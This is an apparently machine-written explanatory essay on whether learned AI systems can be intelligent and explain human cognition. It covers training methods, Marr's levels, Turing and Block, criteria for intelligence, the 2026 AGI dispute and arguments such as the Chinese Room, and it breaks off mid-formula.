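# Can machine learning produce intelligence, and do learned models explain human cognition?

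## What machine learning is, and the two questions asked about it

Machine learning is a way of programming computers in which an algorithm derives the rules for a task from data, instead of a person writing them. A programmer could build a spam filter by listing words typical of junk mail. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted and runs a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose program until its output agrees with the sorting. Most of the AI systems that became famous after 2012, from face recognition to chatbots, got their abilities by learning. As of late 2026, the best of them score 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics problems, and have helped solve long-standing open problems, as OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*. They can also run an engineering project for days while directing hundreds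 of subordinate AI agents, as Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists ask whether a machine that learned its abilities from data can be intelligent, and whether it can explain how people think.

Much of the debate goes back to three works from the early years of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. The philosopher Carlos Zednik argued in *Will Machine Learning Yield Machine Intelligence?* (2018) that learned systems may well come to run algorithms like those in human brains, since they learn from the same texts, images and roads as people. The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that a machine with a human-like mind would have to build models of what causes what, whereas the networks of the day mostly recognised patterns.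 The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that such networks generalise well only to cases close to their training examples, and that general intelligence would also need other techniques.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that stand for the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the following layer. The numbers in the last layer are the output, perhaps one score for "cat" and one for "dog". A network is called "deep" if it has layers between the first and the last, sometimes dozens of them. The word "neural" comes from a loose analogy with nerve cells, and people have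 long disagreed about how far the analogy holds.

Before training, the weights are random numbers and the output is worthless. To improve it the developers define a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the wanted ones. The training algorithm then applies one rule over and over:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $L(\theta)$ for the loss they produce. The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. Because of the minus sign, every weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that keeps the steps short. This procedure is called gradient descent.

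For example, suppose a network has one weight $w$ and outputs $w$ times the input. Its only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6. With $w = 1$, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises the weight by 0.8, to 1.8. Now the output is 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. The next step raises the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, although nobody wrote "multiply by three" in the program.

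Real networks do this on a much larger scale. According to Marcus, the network that set off the current wave of interest in 2012 had 60 million parameters and learned from roughly a million photographs in about a thousand categories. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient for all the weights in a single sweep from the output layer back to the input. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but not the final values of the weights, and to that extent they do not decide how the system solves its problem. Even if they print out every weight, they may be unable to say what procedure the network follows. This difficulty is known as the Black Box Problem.

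The same update rule is used in very different kinds of training, which vary in where the loss comes from. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer. Zednik gives the example of a bank that assesses loans. Its data pair each former applicant's income, age and address with a record of repayment, and the trained system estimates the risk of lending to a new applicant. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward (a number, such as the score in a game) instead of a right answer, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Lake and colleagues describe a program from 2015 that learned to play a large class of simple video games from only the pixels and the score, and matched or beat people at many of them.

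### Training a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start by learning to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is low if the token that really comes next received a high probability. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), with the sign turned round so that lower is better, the loss for one text of $T$ tokens is

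$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; if it gave one in a hundred, 4.6.

When a model learns to predict the next word of a text, the right answer is already in the text, so developers need no one to label it and can use a large part of what people have put online. The task is harder than it sounds, because predicting the next word of a story well means keeping track of who is where and what has just happened. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events behind the words. Tests are needed to find out whether a given network makes those inferences or relies on something simpler.

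Prediction is only the first stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it documents the whole training of one family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. A second stage used 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question answering, and a third used long documents so that the model could handle long inputs. The model then trained on example answers, many with the reasoning written out step by step, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally by reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the stages through long documents took about 47 days and the later stages about nine, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. The total cost was about $2.75 million.

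The order of the later stages is clearer than what they contribute. *Controllable AI* (2026) takes the view that training on example answers mostly brings out and formats abilities that pretraining had already produced. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from its own outputs. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained with checks of this sort. Its first stage was also broader, because the system turns images and sound into tokens and learns to predict those along with the text. "It only learned to predict the next word" was a fair summary of the language models of 2020. Chatbots still produce their answers one token at a time, but the summary is out of date as an account of what developers train them to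 do.

### Training distribution and inductive bias

The training distribution is the range of examples, with their frequencies, from which a system learns. A system can do well on it for the wrong reason. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks all under cloud, and the network had learned to detect the weather.

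Frequency in the training data matters as well as range. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to how much more often the number 30 appears in ordinary text. A program that simply counted would show no such gap. The result is too old to tell us much about how well current models count, but it shows a pattern to look for in other tests. If a model's accuracy rises and falls with the frequency of the answer, its ability is probably not what it appears to be.

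Outsiders cannot inspect the training distribution of the leading models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a "proprietary mix" that includes public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. An outsider who claims that such a model has solved a new kind of problem therefore has to argue that the problem is new without seeing the training data.

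Data alone never determine what a learner should conclude. Suppose the training examples pair 1 with 1, 2 with 4 and 3 with 9. Squaring fits and gives 16 for the next case, but infinitely many other formulas fit the same three points and give something else. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Designers build in some of this bias. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filter to every part of the picture, so it treats a circle in the bottom right as the same shape as one in the top left, even if no training image had a circle in the bottom right. A learner can also acquire bias from earlier, related tasks, and Lake and colleagues allow for both routes. Much of the disagreement between the three works is about how much bias a learner needs at the start. Zednik expects the learner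 to be shaped mostly by the data, and concedes in a note that this is a strong empiricist thesis.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that fully understanding an information-processing system means understanding it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the rules for manipulating them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the computation.

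Marr's example was a cash register. It computes sums, and addition is the right operation because the total for a purchase must not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. Two registers can agree on every total but use different algorithms, with one adding digit by digit in decimal and the other adding in binary. Either algorithm could run on cogwheels or transistors.

Marr's scheme helps identify what engineers don't know about a trained network. Keller and Eisenmann observe that engineers understand the hardware, can write down every matrix multiplication the software performs, and chose the loss themselves, yet the finished model's abilities keep surprising them. The architecture prescribes the same multiplications whatever the network has learned, so they are more like a programming language than a program. The algorithm, in Marr's sense, is what a particular set of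 weights makes them carry out. A network that adds, for example, might carry digits or look up memorised sums, and engineers can know every multiplication without knowing which method it uses.

Even the top-level description of a network can be wrong, because the loss records what the developers wanted, which may differ from what the network learned, as it did with the tank network. The vocabulary of a description doesn't determine its level either. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes this point about formalisms in general, so a researcher can use logical rules to describe a network's behaviour without claiming that the weights encode any.

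### Where the two questions part

Chess shows why "is it intelligent?" and "does it explain human thinking?" need separate answers. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster looks at perhaps a hundred before choosing a move. People who judge by results may well call Deep Blue intelligent, at least at chess, but hardly anyone would offer it as an account of how Kasparov chose his moves. Deep Blue ran mostly on hand-written rules, but engines that learn to evaluate positions still search far more of them than any person could. Conversely, a small program that forgets the words on a list in the same pattern as people do may explain something about human memory, though nobody would call it intelligent.

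In Marr's terms, a chess engine and a grandmaster face the same computational problem but solve it with different algorithms. Because the problem is the same, psychologists can use the engine's move, which is the best or close to it, as a standard for measuring human mistakes. They cannot use the engine to learn what procedure produced those mistakes.

Lake and colleagues limit their claims to AI that aims to emulate human cognition or draw on it. They say their article has little bearing on work with other aims, which they call perfectly reasonable, and they cite a well-known textbook's remark that the quest for artificial flight succeeded once people stopped imitating birds and took up aerodynamics. Others often cite the paper without this restriction. A system that solves open problems in mathematics does not refute Lake and colleagues, because they never said that only a human-like machine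 could do so. Similarly, proving that a model learns quite unlike a child does not settle whether it is intelligent, unless one assumes that intelligence must be human-like. Marcus addresses a different question, whether deep learning by itself can reach general intelligence, and the performance of later systems is direct evidence on that question.

Judging a learned system on either question therefore starts with a criterion for intelligence. The next step is to examine the arguments that learning could never be enough, since a sound one would make testing pointless. If none is sound, the system can be tested on cases beyond its training examples, new combinations of familiar parts, unfamiliar problems and questions about causes, and on how much experience it needed to handle them. Different algorithms can produce the same good behaviour, so the inside of the network has to be examined too.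 All of this has to come before any claim about what, if anything, the model explains about human thinking.

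## Deciding what would count as intelligence

Anyone judging whether a learned system is intelligent has to choose between criteria about behaviour and criteria about inner workings. A behavioural criterion covers only what the system achieves, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem, while a criterion about inner workings also covers how it does so. For people, the two almost always give the same verdict, because someone who can answer a hundred unrehearsed questions about a novel has almost certainly read and understood it. A machine may have reached its answers quite differently, so whether it counts as intelligent can depend entirely on which criterion is used.

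### Turing's test and Block's lookup table

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural criterion in 1950. Because "thinking" is so hard to define, he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. *Understanding Is a Process* describes how an interrogator questions a machine and a person, reads their written answers, and tries to tell which is which. The machine succeeds if it convinces the interrogator that it is the human. Turing thought a machine would do this by 2000.

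The test's difficulty depends a good deal on the judges. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus attribute the reported pass by a chatbot called Eugene Goostman to superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of people with no expertise. Later results are harder to dismiss. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges chose the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans, according to Erika Johnson's article for the university. The argument continued after this result because intelligence requires more than passing the test.

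The debate over what counts as intelligence did not end, partly because of an argument the philosopher Ned Block made in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. Block imagined a machine whose makers have written out, in advance, every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a message arrives, the machine looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the reply stored beside it. Up to that length, it converses as well as its makers could, but only by copying stored replies. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", a line Zednik quotes in *Will Machine Learning Yield Machine Intelligence?*.

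The table would have to be very large. It needs separate entries for conversations that differ in a single early word, because the right reply may depend on that word: if a user mentions a dog called Rex at the start and asks for the dog's name at the end, "Rex" is correct only for that beginning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and an exchange of 200 words, there are 50,000 possibilities at each of 200 positions:

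$$50{,}000^{200} = 10^{200 \times \log_{10} 50{,}000} \approx 10^{940}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so a table that stored one entry on every atom would need $10^{860}$ universes. Most of those word strings are gibberish, and Block's machine can do without them, but the table would still be far too large. If only ten of the 50,000 words made sense at each point, $10^{200}$ entries would remain. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) calculates $10^{400}$ entries for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a conversation of 100 words. No physical machine could be a lookup-table machine of this kind, and no language model is one, since the models have something like $10^{12}$ parameters.

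This does not refute Block, whose argument is about what intelligence is. He defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that two systems could match in all their actual and possible behaviour, yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute the claim that intelligence is simply the right behaviour, even if nobody could build it. A critic can object that the behaviour does not quite match, since the table has no entry for word 201, but people's conversations are finite too, and Block can always imagine a longer table.

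Because a complete table of replies is impossible, a machine that holds a long conversation on subjects of the judge's choosing cannot be reading its replies off one. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about how it works, even if behaviour does not define intelligence. The evidence weakens as the test gets narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* describes a "mini Turing test" in which the computer scientist Judea Pearl imagines giving a machine a story and asking it only about causes and effects. Pearl had to consider whether a machine could pass it trivially with a large table of questions and answers. For a fixed examination with a few hundred published questions, a table of the answers would fit on a phone. A system could also fall between a complete table and real understanding by storing many fragments and combining them by shallow rules. This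 takes far less space than $10^{940}$ entries and may work well until somebody asks an unusual question.

Block's case also rests on an intuition that the table is stupid. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, tested whether ordinary people share such intuitions. Their experiments had 598 participants, most of whom had never programmed. After ten minutes of learning a simple programming language, participants watched pairs of agents in a maze, read the program behind each agent, and picked the better program. The programs in each pair differed in only one respect: the number of steps to the goal, the length of the program, or the share of all possible mazes it would solve. In one pair, both agents walked into the same wall, so only their code differed. People preferred shorter programs and those that would solve more mazes,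 although nobody had told them to consider other mazes.

Bigelow and Ullman conclude that people intuitively look beyond performance to the algorithm. Participants' preference for programs that solve more mazes is weaker support for Block than it seems, because a behaviourist also cares what an agent would do in other mazes. Their preference for shorter programs fits his view better, because the two programs in each of those pairs did equally well on the maze and across mazes in general. But participants chose the "better" program, and people may prefer a tidy program without thinking it more intelligent.

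### Algorithmic Similarity

Zednik takes Block's example as a reason to look for a criterion based on a machine's inner workings. His proposal, Algorithmic Similarity, is that a machine is intelligent if it runs algorithms, meaning rules and representations, similar to those human brains run. This compares machines and brains at the middle of Marr's three levels, so a silicon machine can qualify, but giving the same answers as humans isn't enough. Zednik picks algorithms because cognitive science usually describes the mind in terms of them, and *Will Machine Learning Yield Machine Intelligence?* adds in a note that a similar criterion could use some other theoretical notion.

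Zednik offers Algorithmic Similarity as a sufficient condition for intelligence, but not a necessary one. He says that machines whose algorithms resemble ours have "a particularly strong case", but that there may be other ways for a machine to be intelligent. If researchers found that a trained network used algorithms quite unlike ours, then on his view this would be evidence neither for nor against its intelligence. Oddly, this means that Block's table can fail to meet the criterion without being shown to be unintelligent, even though that verdict prompted the search for the criterion. Anyone who wants to call the table unintelligent needs a further principle.

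The first difficulty is deciding what counts as "similar." Marr's two cash registers, one adding in decimal and the other in binary, run different algorithms only if the notation counts, since both start at the right, add, and carry. A coarse enough description makes Deep Blue similar to Kasparov, since both considered moves and compared the results, while a fine enough one makes any two people dissimilar, or even one person before and after learning a shortcut. Zednik does not say how detailed the description should be. One workable answer is to choose the level of detail according to what the algorithm has to explain. If the aim is to predict which sums a system will get wrong, the description should be just detailed enough to separate systems that make different mistakes. But the judge then has to decide which mistakes matter, and two careful judges could disagree.

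A more awkward question is which of the brain's algorithms count. The brain stem regulates breathing, so a medical ventilator that followed the same rule would satisfy the criterion as worded, though nobody thinks a ventilator is intelligent. Restricting the comparison to algorithms that produce intelligent behaviour would require a way of recognising such behaviour, which the criterion was meant to supply. Even with that restriction, some of the algorithms that qualify would not seem intelligent. Most adults know that seven eights are fifty-six because they memorised it, so a machine that did the same would use a lookup table.

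There is a fairly good case for treating similarity to the human brain as sufficient for intelligence. People are the one case of intelligence that everybody accepts, and if their algorithms are what makes them intelligent, a machine with the same algorithms should be intelligent too. (Zednik notes that those persuaded by John Searle's Chinese Room argument deny that running the right algorithm is ever enough.) As a necessary condition, similarity to the brain would be arbitrary, since it would rule out any animal or extraterrestrial that solved hard problems in its own way. Algorithmic Similarity is therefore most useful where a judge has already found a close match, and of little use for judging a machine that may be intelligent in an unfamiliar way.

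### Criteria without the brain

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a criterion in 2007 that does not mention people. On their definition, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues put it, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Legg and Hutter gave this a mathematical form, in which the score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

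The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much, so simple environments get most of the weight.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. In practice, researchers pick a set of test environments, and people who agree on the definition can still disagree about which ones to include. The measure is also purely behavioural. A lookup table that covered enough of the simple environments would score well, so Block's objection to Turing's test also applies to this measure.

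Choi's proposal of 2026 responds to that objection without making the brain the standard. It defines the "intelligence density" of a system $S$ as

$$I(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $C(S)$ is the length of the full description of the system, program and data included, and $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can produce for different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one is no help in describing the other. This condition keeps a river from scoring highly, since its flow down a slope of 31 degrees is almost the same output as its flow at 30.

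Multiplication shows how the measure works. A table of the products of single digits has 100 entries of about seven bits each, so it takes 700 bits. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 100, which is 6.6, by 700 gives a density of about 0.01. Adding about 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying brings the description to 800 bits, and it then covers numbers of any length, given enough scratch paper. Two numbers of $n$ digits have about $10^{2n}$ possible inputs, which gives a density of $6.6n/800$, or roughly 0.8 for numbers of a hundred digits and 8 for numbers of a thousand. Extending the table instead makes its size grow much faster than the logarithm of its outputs, so the density falls towards zero. For Block's table of 100-word conversations, it is about $10^{-400}$. Choi therefore says that a system knows a domain if its description stays the same size while the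 number of its outputs grows without limit, and that it memorises if the description has to grow with the outputs.

This criterion concerns the inside of a system but requires very little knowledge of it. A judge needs the size of the network's weights and a way to check its answers, but does not have to solve the Black Box Problem. As a result, very simple devices also qualify. A short program for addition knows addition, and Choi accepts this, placing intelligence on a continuum from logic gates to brains. By the same reasoning, a two-line program that repeats whatever the user types knows how to copy. Specialised devices have a higher density than a brain, and Choi attributes the brain's low density to its breadth, so density does not rank systems by intelligence in any ordinary sense.

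Choi counts language models among the systems that know, because their weights stay fixed while the number of possible outputs grows. But to know a particular domain, a model must also give correct outputs as the problems get larger, and only tests can establish whether it does. GPT-4 counted to 30 far more reliably than to 29, so it did not know counting in Choi's sense.

### The 2026 dispute over human-level AI

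In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at San Diego. They hold that current language models already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with human-like breadth of ability. Their argument depends largely on their criterion for intelligence. As Johnson describes it, they require strong performance in each of many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and they set the bar at what individual people can do. They do not require a machine to know everything or be free of false memories, because no single person meets either standard. The machine also does not have to resemble a person internally or have a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost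 entirely through text and synthetic speech.

They then sort the evidence into tiers. The first, the level of Turing's test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and they judged that the best models had reached both tiers. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. OpenAI has since published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model found the solution, so even the top tier looks less remote. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) sensibly cautions against crediting one system with abilities that are spread over several. It notes that OpenAI's released model, GPT-6 Astra, helped to check the proof but did not find it.

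Quattrociocchi and colleagues spend much of their reply disputing the criterion for intelligence. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar settings, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and that Chen's group weakened it to success on benchmarks. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could do the same with new pictures, yet few would credit pigeons with abstract reasoning. In a more recent comparison, language models often agreed with human raters about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts where the people withheld judgement for lack of evidence.

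These two arguments are in tension. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results, so under their definition the process matters only as evidence of how a system will behave in untested environments. The news example fits that reading, because misplaced confidence is a difference in behaviour that a wider test would detect. Some of the group's other evidence is out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks and that some of the open problems solved by AI were just obscure. Models now run engineering projects for days, and the Navier–Stokes problem is well known.

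Other critics object to the comparison itself. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, calls the symmetry between human minds and language models fictitious. Vannacci argues that the concept of intelligence comes from humans, whose mechanisms we only partly understand, whereas engineers designed the models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. This overstates what the engineers know, since choosing the training objective does not solve the Black Box Problem. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that Chen's group slips from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", and concludes that the group's question is the bigger fault.

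That complaint gained force in September. On the 3rd, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), he left readers to decide whether the model qualified but said he thought it did. A few days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

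OpenAI has more than one definition. Its charter describes systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", while elsewhere it refers to systems that are generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticises both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. In the same article, the computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. He is confident that someone will find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but this would not persuade Chen's group, because they never required a system to have every human ability.

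Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports other standards that lead to different answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of ability. He argues that AGI arrived years ago, because the first large language models were general though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, expects a truly intelligent system to learn and reason much better than people while having read far less. This resembles François Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra impressive but wants to know how robust its abilities are and how it works, so his standard covers both performance and mechanism.

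Applied to the leading models of late 2026, the criteria give the following verdicts.

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Passing as human in conversation (Turing) | Met, by GPT-4.5 in 2025 |
| The breadth and depth of an individual person (Chen's group) | Met, by their tiers of evidence |
| Every cognitive ability people have (Walsh) | Not met while a single gap remains |
| Achieving goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | A matter of degree, with no line where intelligence begins |
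| Unlimited correct outputs from a fixed description (Choi) | Met in any domain where accuracy holds as problems grow |
| Learning and reasoning better than people from far less reading (Bach) | Not met |
| Algorithms like those of human brains (Zednik) | Unknown until someone identifies the algorithms |

The standard of an individual person is the most usable of these for judging what a machine can do, because it requires neither perfection nor human anatomy. Block's table shows why the tests must include cases that the system could not have stored. Without them, a pass may reflect only the contents of its training data. Algorithmic Similarity is better suited to the separate question of whether a model explains human thinking, because there the model needs to resemble people.

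## Checking the arguments that learning cannot be enough

Testing a learned system is worthwhile only if the result is not settled in advance, and several philosophers and scientists have argued that it is. Some claim that a system trained on data could never do what intelligent people do. Others accept that it might, but claim that it would not understand anything. A capable machine would refute the first claim, but no performance could refute the second.

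### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument is about understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He uses the rulebook to work out which characters to send back, identifying each one only by its shape. The rules are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word of the conversation.

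Searle argues from three premises. The first is that programs handle symbols by their shape alone. The second is that minds have thoughts with meaning, such as a thought about rain. The third is that handling symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning, and he offers the Chinese room as proof. He concludes that running a program is never enough for having a mind. He thinks brains produce minds because of their particular biology, much as stomachs digest because of theirs.

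Block's lookup table argument applies only to one unintelligent way of producing good answers, but Searle's applies to every program, however clever, whether programmers wrote the rules or gradient descent found them. For a modern language model, the rulebook would be a list of weights with instructions to multiply and add. If the model had a trillion weights and Searle did one multiplication a second, he would need more than 30,000 years to produce a single token. If the argument works, no improvement in training could produce understanding, because training only changes the rules.

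The best reply is that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong place. In the room he does the job of a processor, and nobody thinks that a processor understands Chinese. The whole system, made up of Searle, the rulebook and his notes, may still understand it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He argued that he would then be the whole system and still would not understand Chinese.

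Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems that share very little. If someone asked him in English what the last Chinese story was about, he would have no idea, but if they asked in Chinese, the right answer would come out. The English speaker may notice no understanding, but that doesn't prove there is none, since people notice hardly anything of what their own brains do. These points don't prove that the room understands Chinese, but they remove most of the story's force as an argument. The story relies on our finding it obvious that a man shuffling paper understands nothing, and few people have reliable intuitions about a man who shuffles paper for 30,000 years to produce each word.

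Searle assumed that the Chinese room's answers were perfect, so no test result could count against his argument, and the argument gives no reason to expect a learned system to fail at any task.

### Bishop's extension to causes

The computer scientist Mark Bishop draws a similar conclusion about present-day AI in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*. Judea Pearl blames deep learning's mistakes on its reliance on curve fitting and recommends machines that reason about causes. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis want machines built to grasp time, space and causality from the start. Bishop thinks neither remedy would work, because a machine that merely computes cannot understand anything, including causes. In his view, expecting it to understand is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like touring Oxford's colleges and libraries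 and then asking to see the university.

Bishop has another argument for this, which he calls "dancing with pixies". A computer running a program on a fixed input passes through a fixed series of states. A ticking clock also passes through a series of states, and we can match each one to a state of the computer. If going through these states were enough for conscious experience, the clock would have the experience too, and so would almost everything else. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that computation is not enough for consciousness. The usual reply is that a program also determines what the computer would have done with a different input, while the clock would have gone through the same states whatever the input. The argument is also only about experience, and a machine without experience might still solve every problem it is given.

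An older argument about ability, which Bishop also draws on, comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who based it on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, and so cannot be following such rules themselves. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, but not one that an ordinary computer could carry out. The weak step is the claim about human mathematicians. The statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody can check the consistency of rules as complicated as those of a whole mind. A machine can also prove that the statement is true if the rules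 are consistent.

Bishop's 2021 claims about what machines can do have held up poorly. He saw almost no progress in getting machines to "seamlessly apply knowledge from one domain into another". One reason he gave is that neural networks represent things as points in a space, where distance compares any two of them. He asked what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" could be, and concluded that classical networks suit much the same numerical problems as statistical regression. But points in a space of many dimensions don't need to be in any order. Two words can be close in one direction and far apart in another, so the space can represent many different relations. Language models represent words this way, and they write working programs and proofs. This doesn't affect the Chinese Room argument, but it does mean that we should test machines for understanding in the sense of carrying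 knowledge from one field to another.

### Bringsjord's definition of learning

In the same volume as Zednik's 2018 paper, the logician Selmer Bringsjord and three colleagues deny that machine-learning systems learn at all. They take their standard from how mathematics has been taught since Euclid. By this standard, someone has really learned a function, such as squaring, only if they can answer questions about its definition, give its value for any given number, and support the answers with correct proofs. They chose a standard that an examiner can apply because they consider "understanding" a murky concept.

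Bringsjord and his colleagues go on to argue that a machine-learning system receives a limited set of inputs and outputs and ends up with something that approximates the function. It can produce values but no proofs, so they conclude that it has not really learned the function. They hold that the same reasoning applies to every current form of machine learning, not only neural networks.

Bringsjord and his colleagues illustrate the gap with a calculus textbook exercise, which asks for a proof that $4x - 5$ approaches 7 as $x$ approaches 3. The distance between $4x - 5$ and 7 is $4|x - 3|$, so a student can keep it below any chosen margin $\epsilon$ by keeping $x$ within $\epsilon/4$ of 3, which completes the proof. They asked what machine that had learned this function could do the same. A network trained on pairs such as 2 and 3, or 4 and 11, couldn't, because its only output is a number.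 But language models also learn from textbooks. They now do this exercise easily, and the best of them write computer-checked proofs of research results. A defender of the argument could object that such a model reads the function's definition instead of working it out from examples, but the student reads the definition too.

People often fail this standard. A child learns to walk, to recognise her grandmother and to speak without proving anything. Most adults can do long multiplication, but few could prove that the method always works. Bringsjord and his colleagues more or less accept this. They reviewed psychology's accounts of learning and found only one that fits their definition, Jean Piaget's theory that good schooling eventually brings people to reason in formal logic. They conclude that the other accounts fall far short of describing real learning. It seems more natural to conclude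 that they have defined mathematical mastery, one of the many things people can learn. Most human learning doesn't meet their definition and some current models do, so it cannot be what separates people from machines.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument against learning. It offers a mathematical proof that no one can feasibly build a human-like system by learning from data. In the proof, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has unlimited error-free samples of how people behave and can use any existing or future learning method.

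In their formal version, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ binary digits, and $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours. For each situation, $B_s$ is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show. The engineer can draw as many pairs of situation and behaviour as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and has room for a program of length $K$. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most that length for an algorithm $A$ such that

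$$p_A - g \ge \epsilon(n), \qquad \text{where } g = |B_s| / |B|$$

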